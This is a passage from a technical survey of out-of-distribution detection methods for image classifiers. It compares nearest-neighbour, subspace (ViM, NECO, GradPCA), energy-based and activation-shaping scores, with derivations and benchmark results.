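Scaling the features to unit length is essential. On an ImageNet ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss, it cut the average FPR95 from about 99% to 38.5%. Sun and colleagues attribute this to ID features being longer than OOD features. For example, two ID features of length 30 at an angle of 20° are 10.4 apart, while an OOD feature of length 5 is only 5 away from a training feature of the same length at an angle of 60°. After scaling, these distances become 0.35 and 1, so the ID feature is correctly the closer one.

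The choice of k, the number of neighbors, depends on the training set. Validation over ten values between 1 and 5,000 gave 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class, so the thousandth neighbor is close to the edge of a typical class. The ImageNet score therefore measures how closely most of a class surrounds the new feature, much like a distance to the whole class.

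Storing 2,048 features, at four bytes each, for all 1.28 million ImageNet training images takes about 10 gigabytes. With a fast search library, the detector needed 10.3 milliseconds per image, compared with 7.0 for softmax confidence. Using the features of a random 1% of the images and reducing k to 10 cut the time to 7.0 milliseconds and left the average FPR95 almost unchanged (54.3% instead of 54.7%).

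On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with ordinary training, the neighbour score's average FPR95 was 29.2%, compared with 37.9% for the Mahalanobis score. The Mahalanobis score was better on three of the five test sets, including house numbers (9.2% compared with 28.0%), but much worse on Places365 scenes (83.5% compared with 47.8%). On an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50, the neighbour score had an FPR95 of 54.7%, compared with 87.4% for the Mahalanobis score and 58.4% for the energy score. However, the energy score had a higher AUROC than the neighbour score (86.2% compared with 84.4%).

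Sun and colleagues attribute the nearest-neighbour score's gain over the Mahalanobis score to dropping the Gaussian assumption. But their score also scales the features, which Lee and colleagues' original Mahalanobis score does not. In Müller and Hein's study of 44 ImageNet networks, Gaussians fitted to scaled features did better than nearest neighbours, so much of the gain may come from the scaling.

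The detector also has a theoretical justification. If k of n training features lie within distance r_k of ẑ, the density of training features there is roughly

p̂(ẑ) = k / (n · c · r_k^(d−1))

where d is the number of entries in a feature and c is a constant. The exponent is d − 1 because features of length 1 lie on the surface of a sphere. A threshold on r_k is therefore a threshold on estimated density. Sun and colleagues prove that this gives the same decisions as an estimated Bayes classifier, the best possible rule if the estimates are right. The proof assumes that OOD features are spread evenly over the region where ID features are rare. It thus takes for granted that unfamiliar inputs land outside the clusters, which is the very thing in doubt.

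### ViM and the part of a feature outside the training subspace

Distance to neighbours treats all directions alike. Subspace scores instead distinguish the directions in which training features vary most from those in which they vary little. The low-variance directions also carried much of the signal for the Mahalanobis distance on house numbers.

*ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) starts from the directions of the feature space that the last layer ignores. It cites Cook, Zare and Gader, who altered images so that their features changed only along such directions. The images ended up looking like no training image, yet the classifier's confidence stayed high.

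ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, first moves the origin of the feature space to o = −W⁺b, where the rows of W are the weight vectors, b contains the biases and ⁺ denotes a pseudo-inverse. At this point the logits are as close to zero as possible. The method then finds the D directions in which the training features, measured from o, have the largest average squared length. If P projects onto the subspace spanned by these directions, the residual is the length of whatever lies outside it:

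r(x) = ‖(z − o) − P(z − o)‖

To combine the residual with the logits, Wang and colleagues treat it as the logit of an extra, "virtual" class for OOD inputs. The residual and the logits have different scales, so they multiply the residual by

α = (average largest logit) / (average residual)

with both averages taken over training images. The score is the softmax probability of the virtual class:

ViM(x) = exp(α r(x)) / (Σ_c exp(f_c) + exp(α r(x)))

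A high value means OOD. Ranking inputs by this probability is the same as ranking them by

α r(x) − log Σ_c exp(f_c)

which is the scaled residual minus the energy score. Suppose the average largest logit is 12 and the average residual is 4, so that α is 3. An input with a residual of 4 and an energy score of 12 gets a virtual-class probability of 50%. If the residual is 5 and the energy score is 9, the probability is 99.8%.

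The two terms catch different inputs. On BiT, a large ResNet variant trained on ImageNet, the AUROCs were:

| Score | Textures | iNaturalist | Average of four test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 81.1% | 84.5% | 78.5% |
| Residual alone | 97.7% | 76.8% | 84.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 97.3% | 85.7% | 86.6% |
| ViM | 98.9% | 89.3% | 90.9% |

Textures had the largest average residual of the four sets, at 8.16, and iNaturalist's plants and animals had the smallest, at 4.65. Wang and colleagues therefore list small residuals as a limitation of ViM, and two other detectors beat it on iNaturalist. On a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, ViM's average AUROC was 96.2%, only slightly above the Mahalanobis score's 96.0%.

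The number of directions D matters little within a wide range. They kept 1,000 directions (the number of ImageNet classes) for networks whose feature vectors have more than 1,500 entries, and 512 for the rest.

### NECO and the orthogonality of unfamiliar features

Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*, give a reason why unfamiliar inputs might leave the training subspace. They trained a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and repeatedly compared each class mean with the average feature of an OOD dataset, either CIFAR-100 or house numbers. As training continued, these vectors became closer to perpendicular. They added this pattern to the four of neural collapse as NC5:

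cos(μ_c, μ_OOD) → 0 for every class c

where μ_OOD is the average OOD feature. Their detector measures the share of a feature's length that lies within the main training subspace:

NECO(x) = ‖Pz‖ / ‖z‖

Here P projects onto the directions of greatest variance in the training features, and a high value indicates an ID input. Unlike ViM's residual, this ratio does not depend on the feature vector's length. For example, if the training subspace is the first axis of a plane and o is the origin, the features (3, 4) and (6, 8) have residuals of 4 and 8 but the same ratio, 0.6.

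The supporting theorem states that under NC1, NC2 and NC5 the *average* OOD feature has a score of zero. Ben Ammar and colleagues acknowledge that individual OOD features may have nonzero scores. For example, the features m + u and −m + u, with m inside the subspace and u perpendicular to it, average to u even though each has a substantial part inside the subspace. Features can cancel this way in vision transformers, where they can be negative, but not after a ReLU, where every dot product with a class mean is at least zero and so the average can be zero only if every dot product is zero. Exact orthogonality would then require OOD images to activate none of the entries that are active in any class mean, which is hardly plausible for real images.

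In practice, Ben Ammar and colleagues multiply the ratio by the largest logit, which brings length back in. The table gives average AUROCs over five ImageNet test sets:

| Network | Ratio alone | Largest logit alone | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 91.5% | 93.0% | 94.1% |
| SwinV2 | 78.3% | 76.8% | 80.6% |

On a ResNet-50, the product raised the AUROC from 71.9% to 78.9%, and on DeiT, another vision transformer, from 60.1% to 77.4%. The orthogonality therefore complements the logits but does not replace them. The main results are somewhat optimistic, because they use the number of directions that worked best for each combination of network, training set and OOD test set. However, performance changed little above a certain number, and keeping enough directions to explain 90% of the training variance is a way to choose the number without OOD data.

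Wu and colleagues got a different result on one of the same pairings, CIFAR-10 and house numbers. Even after they fine-tuned a network with outlier exposure, which teaches it to give all classes equal probability on a set of sample outliers, the features of house numbers lay almost in the same subspace as the ID features. Their evidence is a three-dimensional plot involving the weight vectors of only two classes, so it does not refute NC5, but it suggests that orthogonality depends on the network.

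More recent work tries to create the separation during training instead of assuming it. Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, train the network together with two subspaces, one for ID features and one for sample outliers, and penalize overlap between them. An input counts as ID if the first subspace reconstructs its feature better than the second does. The method is not post-hoc, and the second subspace describes only the kinds of outlier used in training.

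### GradPCA

A subspace score can use gradients instead of features. *GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) uses the gradient g(x) of a single network output, such as the largest logit. This vector has one entry per weight, which measures how much the output would change if that weight changed slightly. In practice, the method uses only the weights of one layer.

The method assumes neural tangent kernel alignment, a pattern found in many well-trained networks. The neural tangent kernel is the table of dot products between the gradients of all pairs of training inputs. Under alignment, these products are large for two inputs of the same class and small otherwise, so the gradients lie close to a subspace with about as many dimensions as there are classes. Seleznova and colleagues cite evidence that alignment is more common than neural collapse and appears earlier in training.

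GradPCA computes the average gradient of each class and subtracts the global average ḡ. It finds the main directions of these C vectors from their C × C table of dot products, which avoids a covariance matrix with one row per weight. The score has the same form as NECO's:

s(x) = ‖P(g(x) − ḡ)‖ / ‖g(x) − ḡ‖

Their result applies to any representation h(x), whether a feature or a gradient. Let S be the average of h(X)h(X)ᵀ over ID inputs X. If h(x) has a nonzero component q perpendicular to the range of S, and h is continuous at x, then x lies outside the support of the ID distribution. Because Sq = 0, the average of (q · h(X))² is zero, so q · h(X) = 0 for almost every ID input. But q · h(x) = ‖q‖² > 0, and by continuity q · h is also positive for all inputs close to x. ID inputs therefore almost never occur near x.

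A second theorem allows for errors in estimating S. Suppose that S has rank C and smallest nonzero eigenvalue λ, and that the estimate is off by at most ε. Then x is certainly OOD if the squared share of h(x) inside the estimated subspace is below

1 − 2ε/(λ − ε)

With λ = 1 and ε = 0.05, the limit is 0.89. Once ε reaches a third of λ, the limit falls to zero and the theorem gives no guarantee.

These guarantees can show that an input is OOD but never that it is ID, and they don't establish that OOD inputs leave the subspace. If ID inputs vary even slightly in every direction, S has full rank and the first theorem flags no input. Seleznova and colleagues prove that a detector of this kind can work only if the ID representations span fewer dimensions than the representations of all possible inputs. This rules out the logits, because ID inputs already span all C dimensions. They expect gradients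 to work better than features because an OOD input is less likely to fall into a small subspace of a much larger space, but this argument from dimension isn't a proof.

Seleznova and colleagues tested GradPCA on six combinations of network and training set, where it had the highest average AUROC but did not always come first. On a ResNet pretrained on a large general dataset and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, it reached 94.0%, compared with 95.4% for kernel PCA (a nonlinear subspace method), 92.2% for nearest neighbors and 85.5% for the energy score. On a ResNet-34 trained only on CIFAR-100, nearest neighbors no longer beat the energy score, reaching 83.9% compared with 84.3%. They conclude that scores based on the geometry of ID data benefit most from general-purpose features.

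### Alignment with the classifier's weights

Liu and Qin avoid both stored features and subspaces. Since their theorem places the fully collapsed features of a class along its weight vector, they measure how well a centred feature aligns with the weight vector of the predicted class c:

pScore(x) = cos(w_c, z − μ_G) · ‖w_c‖

The factor ‖w_c‖ allows a wider cone around longer weight vectors, whose classes tend to take up more of the feature space. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, including it raised the average AUROC slightly, from 83.3% to 84.4%. Euclidean distance to the cluster location predicted by the theorem gave only 75.2%. Liu and Qin attribute this to the scale factor λ, which is hard to estimate in a network that has not fully collapsed.

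The full detector adds the L1 norm of the feature:

S(x) = pScore(x) + α‖z‖₁

They choose α from four powers of ten, using images of random noise as the only OOD examples. Scoring an ImageNet image takes 6.84 milliseconds, compared with 9.55 for ViM and 10.31 for the neighbour-based score.

They compared the detector with thirteen others on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 and an ImageNet ResNet-50. The table gives average AUROCs over the six and five test sets of OpenOOD v1.5:

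| Score | What it uses | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | Probabilities | 89.83% | 81.55% |
| ODIN | Probabilities after altering the image | 86.26% | 83.58% |
| Energy | Logits | 90.00% | 84.04% |
| Mahalanobis | Class means and covariance | 69.41% | 60.38% |
| Nearest neighbors | Angles to training features | 92.18% | 82.55% |
| ViM | Residual and energy | 91.88% | 84.44% |
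| fDBD | Distance to decision boundaries | 89.36% | 86.05% |
| GradNorm | Size of a gradient | 56.66% | 83.33% |
| NECO | Subspace ratio and largest logit | 90.03% | 85.93% |
| ReAct | Energy after clipping features | 89.32% | 87.15% |
| DICE | Energy from selected weights | 82.27% | 83.80% |
| ASH | Energy after pruning and rescaling features | 77.41% | 88.71% |
| Scale | Energy after rescaling features | 86.01% | 90.28% |
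| pScore alone | Angle to weight vector | 90.47% | 84.41% |
| pScore with L1 norm | Angle and length | 90.46% | 88.56% |

Neighbors came first on CIFAR-10 but thirteenth of the fifteen on ImageNet, while Scale came first on ImageNet and eleventh on CIFAR-10. Liu and Qin's full detector had the highest average across the two benchmarks, 89.5%, although it came first on neither. ViM and Scale both averaged about 88.2%. The Mahalanobis figures need some caution, because Kim and Yoon measured 88.1% for the original score on the same CIFAR-10 test sets.

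### Angle, length and the reversed ranking

Liu and Qin explain the reversal by what each score leaves out. The neighbor score divides the feature by its length, which keeps only its direction. The energy score and its variants depend on logits, which grow with feature length, but they do not measure whether the feature is near a cluster. Direction should be enough where clusters are tight, as in the CIFAR-10 network. The ImageNet network's clusters are looser, so direction is less reliable and the shortness of OOD features becomes a valuable second signal.

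To test this, they added the L1 norm to the neighbor score. On ImageNet, the average AUROC rose from 82.43% to 86.37%, with the largest gain on iNaturalist (from 86.4% to 92.8%). They report the best of four weights for the norm, so the gain may be slightly overstated. The norm alone reached 78.9%, so direction and length each provide information the other lacks.

Length does not fully explain the L1 norm's benefit, however. Adding the Euclidean norm to pScore raised the ImageNet average only from 84.4% to 85.8%, whereas adding the L1 norm raised it to 88.6%. The L1 norm also reflects how many entries are active. For example, the feature vectors (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both have a Euclidean length of 2, but their L1 norms are 2 and 4. The extra gain would fit Dietterich and Guyer's observation that unfamiliar objects activate fewer entries.

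On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the norm added nothing to pScore. The reversal also does not depend on the training set alone, because on a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, neighbors and Scale were nearly tied, at 93.63% and 93.62%.

In *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) normalize the features only partly, as Janiak and colleagues do, which preserves some of the differences in length. Their score measures how sharply the energy function curves around the feature, and this curvature tends to be greater for OOD inputs. They set the degree of normalization without OOD data by masking logits of ID inputs to imitate unfamiliar ones. They report an average AUROC 1.63 points above that of earlier methods.

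The table also shows that angle and length can explain only part of the reversal. The plain energy score depends on length too, yet it trails neighbors by only 2.2 points on CIFAR-10 and leads by only 1.5 on ImageNet. Most of the reversal comes from the rescaling step in Scale, which lowers the energy score's performance by 4.0 points on CIFAR-10 and raises it by 6.2 on ImageNet.

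## The energy score and activation shaping

Scale is one of several detectors that alter a network's features and then compute the energy score. Liu and colleagues proposed this score as a replacement for softmax confidence and argued that it follows the density of the inputs. The score often detects OOD inputs better than softmax confidence, but the argument about density fails even in a simple Gaussian model.

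### From the softmax denominator to a score

The name comes from physics, where a system is more likely to be in a state of low energy. An energy-based model assigns an energy E(x, c) to each pair of an input x and a class c, and turns the energies into probabilities:

p(c | x) = exp(−E(x, c)) / Σ_j exp(−E(x, j))

This is the softmax if E(x, c) = −f_c. The negative logarithm of the denominator is the free energy E(x), and the energy score S(x) is the same quantity with the opposite sign:

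E(x) = −log Σ_c exp(f_c)

S(x) = −E(x) = log Σ_c exp(f_c)

A high S(x) counts as ID. Taking the logarithm of the softmax for the class m with the largest logit gives

log p_m = f_m + E(x) = f_m − S(x)

The log of the softmax confidence is the free energy plus the largest logit. In-distribution inputs tend to have a higher largest logit and a lower free energy, so the two terms partly cancel. The energy score avoids this by using only the free energy.

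The same formula implies that the energy score S(x) lies between the largest logit, f_m, and f_m + log C, because p_m lies between 1/C and 1. When the classifier is confident, S(x) is almost equal to f_m. The CIFAR-10 picture and the house number mentioned earlier have energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11, and their largest logits are about 11.2 and 7.1, so nearly all of the difference between their energy scores comes from the difference between their largest logits.

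### The 2020 results

Liu and colleagues compared the two scores on Wide ResNets, averaging over six OOD sets for each training set:

| Training data | FPR95, softmax | FPR95, energy | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 51.04% | 33.01% | 90.90% | 91.88% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.41% | 73.60% | 75.53% | 79.56% |
| SVHN | 22.52% | 13.83% | 96.33% | 97.18% |

Both scores were computed from the same networks, so the gain required no extra training. For CIFAR-10, however, FPR95 fell by 18 points while AUROC rose by only one. On textures and house numbers, the energy score had a better FPR95 but a lower AUROC (85.2% compared with 88.5% on textures, and 91.0% compared with 91.9% on house numbers). On these two datasets, it ordered the images better near the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs and worse elsewhere.

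The energy score's advantage over softmax confidence also depends on the network. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) compared softmax confidence, the largest logit and the energy score on a ResNet-50d, a MobileNetV3 and a Swin transformer, and found a different ranking on each.

### Does the energy score follow density?

The argument of Liu and colleagues starts by defining a density from the free energy:

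p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z, so log p(x) = S(x) − log Z

The number Z makes the density integrate to 1. It is nearly impossible to compute but is the same for every input, so it does not affect their ranking. Wu, Ye and colleagues (2024) repeat this reasoning in *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

The algebra is correct if Z is finite, but it only shows that the energy score tracks a density defined from that same score. It doesn't connect that density to the one the training images came from. For the two to match, the classifier would have to learn the true density, which minimizing cross-entropy does not require.

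The Gaussian model from the section on the Mahalanobis score allows an exact check, because both quantities have formulas there. If the classes share the covariance Σ, the density of a feature z is

p(z) = K exp(−½ zᵀΣ⁻¹z) Σ_c exp(f_c)

with logits f_c = w_c · z + b_c as derived there. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

S(z) = log p(z) + ½ zᵀΣ⁻¹z − log K

The energy score therefore lacks the density's penalty on distance from the origin, the same term that cancels out of the softmax.

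The table applies the formula to the earlier two-dimensional example, leaving out the constant log K:

| Feature | Energy score | ½ zᵀΣ⁻¹z | Log density |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0), a class mean | 1.31 | 2 | −0.69 |
| (4, 2) | 1.31 | 10 | −8.69 |
| (0, 0), the midpoint | −2.00 | 0 | −2.00 |
| (20, 0) | 17.31 | 50 | −32.69 |

A threshold of about −1.68 accepts 95% of ID features. At that threshold, the energy score rejects only the midpoint, even though the midpoint is more probable than (4, 2) or (20, 0). The score is exactly the same for (4, 2) as for the class mean, and it ranks (20, 0) as the most in-distribution of the four points, although that point is by far the least probable.

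Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, make the same objection and propose a score without the flaw. Their GEM score replaces each logit with half the negative squared Mahalanobis distance:

GEM(z) = log Σ_c exp(−½ d_c²(z))

Under the Gaussian model with equally common classes, this is the log density up to a constant. *Towards In-distribution Compatibility in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) raises a similar problem with single logits, since an outlier that is unlikely under every class can still have a high logit.

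If density were what mattered, GEM should beat the energy score. Morteza and Li report these averages over the six OOD sets, with the figures for the other two scores taken from earlier work:

| Score | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-100 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 33.01% | 91.88% | 73.60% | 79.56% |
| GEM | 37.21% | 93.23% | 57.03% | 82.67% |
| Mahalanobis | 36.96% | 93.24% | 57.01% | 82.70% |

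Restoring the missing term helped a lot on CIFAR-100, but it raised FPR95 by four points on CIFAR-10. GEM and the Mahalanobis score are almost identical because the nearest class usually dominates GEM's sum, just as the largest logit dominates the energy score.

The results behind these averages vary widely between test sets. For CIFAR-100, Liu and colleagues tested two versions of the LSUN scene photographs, one cropped to size and one shrunk, and whether the missing term helped depended on the version. On the cropped version, the energy score had an FPR95 of 35.3% and the Mahalanobis score 91.2%. On the shrunk version, the figures were 79.5% and 21.2%.

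Models trained to estimate density can detect outliers less well than the energy score does, which is further reason to doubt that density explains the score's success. Liu and colleagues compared their score with the likelihoods of several such models trained on CIFAR-10. When the outliers were images of house numbers, the energy score of an ordinary classifier had an AUROC of 91%. The likelihood from JEM, a classifier also trained as a density model, had an AUROC of 67%, and the likelihood from Glow, a purely generative model, had one of 64%.

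### A level that the training loss does not set

The problem is not limited to Gaussian features. Suppose we add the same vector v to the weight vector of every class. Every logit then changes by v · z. The softmax depends only on differences between logits, so all the probabilities stay the same, and so does the cross-entropy loss. But the energy score changes:

S_new(z) = S(z) + v · z

In the two-dimensional example, adding v = (0, 1) raises the energy score of (4, 2) from 1.31 to 3.31, above that of the class mean. Adding v = (0, −1) instead lowers it to −0.69. The three classifiers give the same probabilities for every input and fit the training labels equally well, so we can't use the labels to determine which energy score is right.

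What settles the matter in practice is weight decay. The penalty on the shifted weights is proportional to

Σ_c ‖w_c + v‖² = Σ_c ‖w_c‖² + 2v · Σ_c w_c + C‖v‖²

which is smallest when v cancels the average weight vector. Weight decay therefore prefers weight vectors that sum to zero. The loss itself does not oppose this. Its gradient with respect to w_c is (p_c − 1[y=c]) z, and these gradients sum to zero over the classes because the probabilities sum to 1. Under plain gradient descent without weight decay, the sum of the weight vectors would keep its random initial value throughout training. Weight decay shrinks it towards zero. This makes the energy score well defined, but for a reason unrelated to where the data lie.

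It also changes what the score measures. Averaging log p_c = f_c − S(x) over the classes gives

S(x) = f̄(x) − (1/C) Σ_c log p_c

where f̄(x) is the average logit. If the weight vectors sum to zero, f̄(x) is the same for every input, and the energy score depends only on the softmax probabilities. It then has no separate information about the level of the logits. Its advantage over softmax confidence is that it uses the logarithms of the small probabilities, which still differ when the largest one is close to 1. With ten classes, suppose each of the nine wrong ones has a probability of 0.001 for one input and 0.000001 for another. The softmax confidences are 0.991 and 0.99999, while the energy scores (with f̄ = 0) are 6.2 and 12.4.

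A constant average also explains a pattern in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), which found that ID inputs have a higher largest logit and OOD inputs have higher logits for the other classes. If the logits always average zero, the second finding follows from the first. With ten classes, the other nine logits average −1 when the largest is 9, and −0.5 when the largest is 4.5.

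It may also explain why Liu and colleagues found that detection with the score T log Σ_c exp(f_c/T) got worse as T rose from 1 to 1,000. At high T, this score approaches the average logit plus a constant, and the average logit is the part that carries the least information about the input.

*TriScore* (2026) addresses a related problem, which is that some classes get larger logits than others across ID data even when the evidence for them is no stronger. It subtracts each class's average ID logit before computing the energy. This removes fixed differences between classes but not the ambiguity described above, because adding v to every weight vector still changes the centred score by v · (z − μ), where μ is the average ID feature.

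### Fine-tuning the energy with outliers

If ordinary training does not set the level of the logits, further training can. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their networks for ten passes through the data on the cross-entropy plus 0.1 times an energy loss:

L_energy = Ave_ID max(0, a − S(x))² + Ave_outliers max(0, S(x) − b)²

The first term penalizes ID images with an energy score below a, and the second penalizes sample outliers with a score above b. The best values were a = 23 and b = 5 for CIFAR-10, and a = 27 and b = 5 for CIFAR-100. The outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a broad collection of web images, after the images that appear in CIFAR were removed.

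The two losses need not conflict, because the network can raise all the logits of an ID image by the same amount, which increases its energy score without changing any class probability. On CIFAR-10, the average FPR95 fell from 33.01% to 3.32%, and the classification error fell from 5.16% to 4.87%.

Outlier exposure, trained on the same data, reached an FPR95 of 8.53%. Its loss on an outlier is −(1/C) Σ_c log p_c, which equals S(x) − f̄(x) by the identity above. If the average logit stays constant, reducing this loss lowers the outlier's energy score, as energy fine-tuning does. Unlike in energy fine-tuning, the only target for ID images is the correct label, and adding the same constant to every logit does not change the loss.

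On CIFAR-100, the average FPR95 was 47.55% with energy fine-tuning and 58.10% with outlier exposure. The Mahalanobis score on the original network averaged 54.04% without training on any outliers. On the shrunk LSUN scenes, its FPR95 was 21.2%, far better than the fine-tuned network's 64.8%, so even training on millions of outliers did not make the network reliable at detecting every kind of unfamiliar picture.

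Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, repeated the comparison on photographs of apple leaves, with a ResNet-18 that distinguishes four diseases and healthy leaves. The 1,600 training outliers came from ImageNet-O, a set of images chosen because ImageNet classifiers get them wrong with high confidence. Instead of copying the 2020 margins, Shah took the median energies that the original network gave to held-out leaves and outliers. The table gives AUROCs:

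| Method | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% |
| Energy score | 51.6% | 77.7% | 40.4% |
| Outlier exposure | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% |
| Energy fine-tuning | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% |

Without fine-tuning, the energy score was hardly better than softmax confidence on any of the three sets, and neither could separate cars from diseased leaves. Shah elsewhere gives 58% for softmax confidence on flowers, which is roughly what 41.5% would become if the ranking were reversed, so it is unclear whether the post-hoc scores perform slightly above or slightly below chance.

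The features of the original network were more informative than its logits. The cosine distance to the five nearest training features separated flowers from leaves with an AUROC of 81%. After energy fine-tuning, this AUROC rose to 98%, so the training had changed the features as well as the logits. Fine-tuning also lowered balanced accuracy (the average over classes) from 93.4% to 92.3%.

Wu, Ye and colleagues avoid collecting outliers by transforming the training images, for example by rotating them or extracting their edges. They train the network to give the transformed images higher free energy than the originals.

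### Blind directions in the last layer

The energy score stays the same when a feature changes in a way that leaves all the logits the same. These changes form the null space of W, the matrix whose rows are the weight vectors. If a feature has 128 numbers, the null space has at least 118 dimensions for ten classes and at least 28 for a hundred. *FEVER-OOD* (Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues, 2024) studied this weakness.

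They also looked at directions outside the null space that barely affect the logits. If a change δ in the feature is perpendicular to the null space, then

‖Wδ‖ ≥ σ_min ‖δ‖

where σ_min is the smallest nonzero singular value of W. When σ_min is 0.01, there is a direction in which a feature can move by 10 while the logit vector moves by only 0.1.

They tried a remedy for each problem. One inserts an extra linear layer that shortens the features before the final layer, and the other adds a multiple of 1/σ_min to the training loss. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 for VOS, a method that trains the network with artificial outliers sampled in feature space. The last column uses the strength of the 1/σ_min penalty that worked best for each length:

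| Feature length | Null-space dimensions | FPR95 | FPR95 with penalty on small σ_min |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (no extra layer) | 118 | 33.30% | 29.16% |
| 96 | 86 | 29.89% | 25.48% |
| 64 | 54 | 31.20% | 27.92% |
| 32 | 22 | 35.65% | 31.17% |
| 10 | 0 | 37.18% | 35.99% |

The last row is the worst in both columns, but it should be the best if the null space were the main cause of errors. Isaac-Medina and colleagues suggest that very short features leave too little room for generating useful outliers. For Dream-OOD, however, which generates its outliers as images, shortening the features to 100 numbers lowered the FPR95 from 51.0% to 42.8% on CIFAR-100 and from 40.0% to 35.6% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. All these results come from a single random seed.

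There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that shortening the features removes the blind spot. Two consecutive linear layers are equivalent to one, so the logits still depend on at most ten directions of the original 128-number feature. The null space disappears only from the new, shorter feature. Any gain must come from how the extra layer changes training.

Nor is the null space the only place where the energy score can miss a difference. The gradient of the score with respect to the feature is

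∂S/∂z = Σ_c p_c w_c

and a small step perpendicular to this single vector leaves the score almost unchanged. In a 128-dimensional feature space, there are 127 such directions, whatever the rank of W. If the classifier is confident, the gradient is close to w_m, so the energy score responds almost only to movement along the weight vector of the predicted class.

### Clipping, dropping, pruning and rescaling

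Activation shaping tries to make the energy score more useful without retraining. Four detectors change the last step of the computation in different ways.

*ReAct* (2021) clips each feature entry z_i to min(z_i, c), where c is a percentile of the entries for ID data, such as the 90th. The detector then computes the logits and the energy score from the clipped feature.

DICE drops weak connections in the last layer and leaves the feature unchanged. It averages the contribution w_ci z_i of each weight w_ci over the training images, keeps the weights with the largest averages and sets the others to zero.

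ASH sets all but the largest entries of each input's feature vector to zero, then enlarges those that remain. The ASH-S variant multiplies them by exp(s/t), where s is the sum of all entries before pruning and t is the sum of the entries that survive.

Scale uses the same kind of factor but does not prune. It multiplies every entry by exp(s/t), where t is again the sum of the largest entries. This doesn't change the direction of the feature, so the ranking of the classes also stays the same if we ignore the biases.

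A made-up example shows what each step does. Take features with ten entries, and let all ten weights of the predicted class be 1, so that its logit is the sum of the entries:

- ID feature: (3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0)
- OOD feature: (2, 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 4, 0.5, 0)

The ID feature has many moderate entries. The OOD feature has a large spike in the eighth entry, which is usually inactive for this class. ReAct clips entries at 2, DICE keeps the weights of the first seven entries, and ASH and Scale use the two largest entries as their top group.

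| Method | ID logit | OOD logit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 7 | 1.4 |
| ReAct | 9 | 5 | 1.8 |
| DICE | 10 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Pruning alone | 5 | 6 | 0.8 |
| ASH-S | 36.9 | 19.3 | 1.9 |
| Scale | 73.9 | 22.5 | 3.3 |

The ratio is more informative than the difference here, because multiplying every score by the same number would increase the difference without improving detection. Pruning alone reverses the order, since it removes half of the ID feature but only a seventh of the OOD feature. Rescaling makes up for this by multiplying the ID feature by e² ≈ 7.4 and the OOD feature by only e^(7/6) ≈ 3.2, because the top two entries hold half of the ID feature's total and six sevenths of the OOD feature's.

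### Why the gap widens on a ResNet-50

The example imitates patterns that researchers have found in ReLU networks. According to Salehi and colleagues, the average activation in an ImageNet ResNet-50 is nearly constant across units for ID data, but uneven for OOD data, with sharp positive peaks. Clipping activations at a high percentile removes much of those peaks and little of the ID features. DICE helps if the peaks reach the predicted class's logit through connections that usually contribute little for training images of that class.

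The factor in ASH and Scale is large when activity is spread across many entries and small when a few dominate. Unfamiliar objects tend to activate fewer entries, so ID features usually get the larger factor. The exponential magnifies even a modest difference in s/t, and the factor then multiplies logits that are already larger for most ID inputs.

Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *DAVIS*, measured all four methods on several ImageNet networks. The table shows the average FPR95 over five far OOD sets:

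| Score | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | ConvNeXt-B | Swin-B | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 65.45% | 64.56% | 78.13% | 61.26% | 67.13% |
| Energy | 59.14% | 53.00% | 50.31% | 78.48% | 80.50% |
| ReAct | 34.64% | 43.99% | 51.60% | 59.40% | 59.11% |
| DICE | 39.66% | 42.14% | 58.78% | 88.95% | 97.91% |
| ASH-S | 25.93% | 32.33% | 54.45% | 99.45% | 98.96% |
| Scale | 24.76% | 36.09% | 48.97% | 97.57% | 98.68% |

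On ResNet-50, Scale cut the energy score's FPR95 by more than half. The gain was smaller on near-OOD inputs such as SSB-hard, where FPR95 fell only from 84.4% to 78.1%.

Scale also helped on the CIFAR-10 networks that Hassan and colleagues tested. On a ResNet-18, it lowered the FPR95 from 35.6% to 21.7% and raised the AUROC from 94.1% to 96.1%. But in Liu and Qin's comparison, it lowered the AUROC by four points on another CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. Whether rescaling helps therefore depends on more than the network's design and training data. The two comparisons also used different test sets.

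### Why the gain does not carry over

The same steps fail on Swin-B and EfficientNet-B0, which is consistent with ASH's poor average over the 44 networks in Müller and Hein's comparison. On Swin-B, ASH-S had an AUROC of 16.5% and Scale 28.5%. Values this far below 50% mean that the scores still largely separate the two groups, but in the wrong direction. On EfficientNet-B0, both methods were close to chance, at about 55%.

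Part of the problem is the energy score itself, which on Swin-B had an AUROC of 62.5% without shaping, compared with 81.8% for softmax confidence. We can't expect a method that magnifies differences in energy to help when those differences are misleading.

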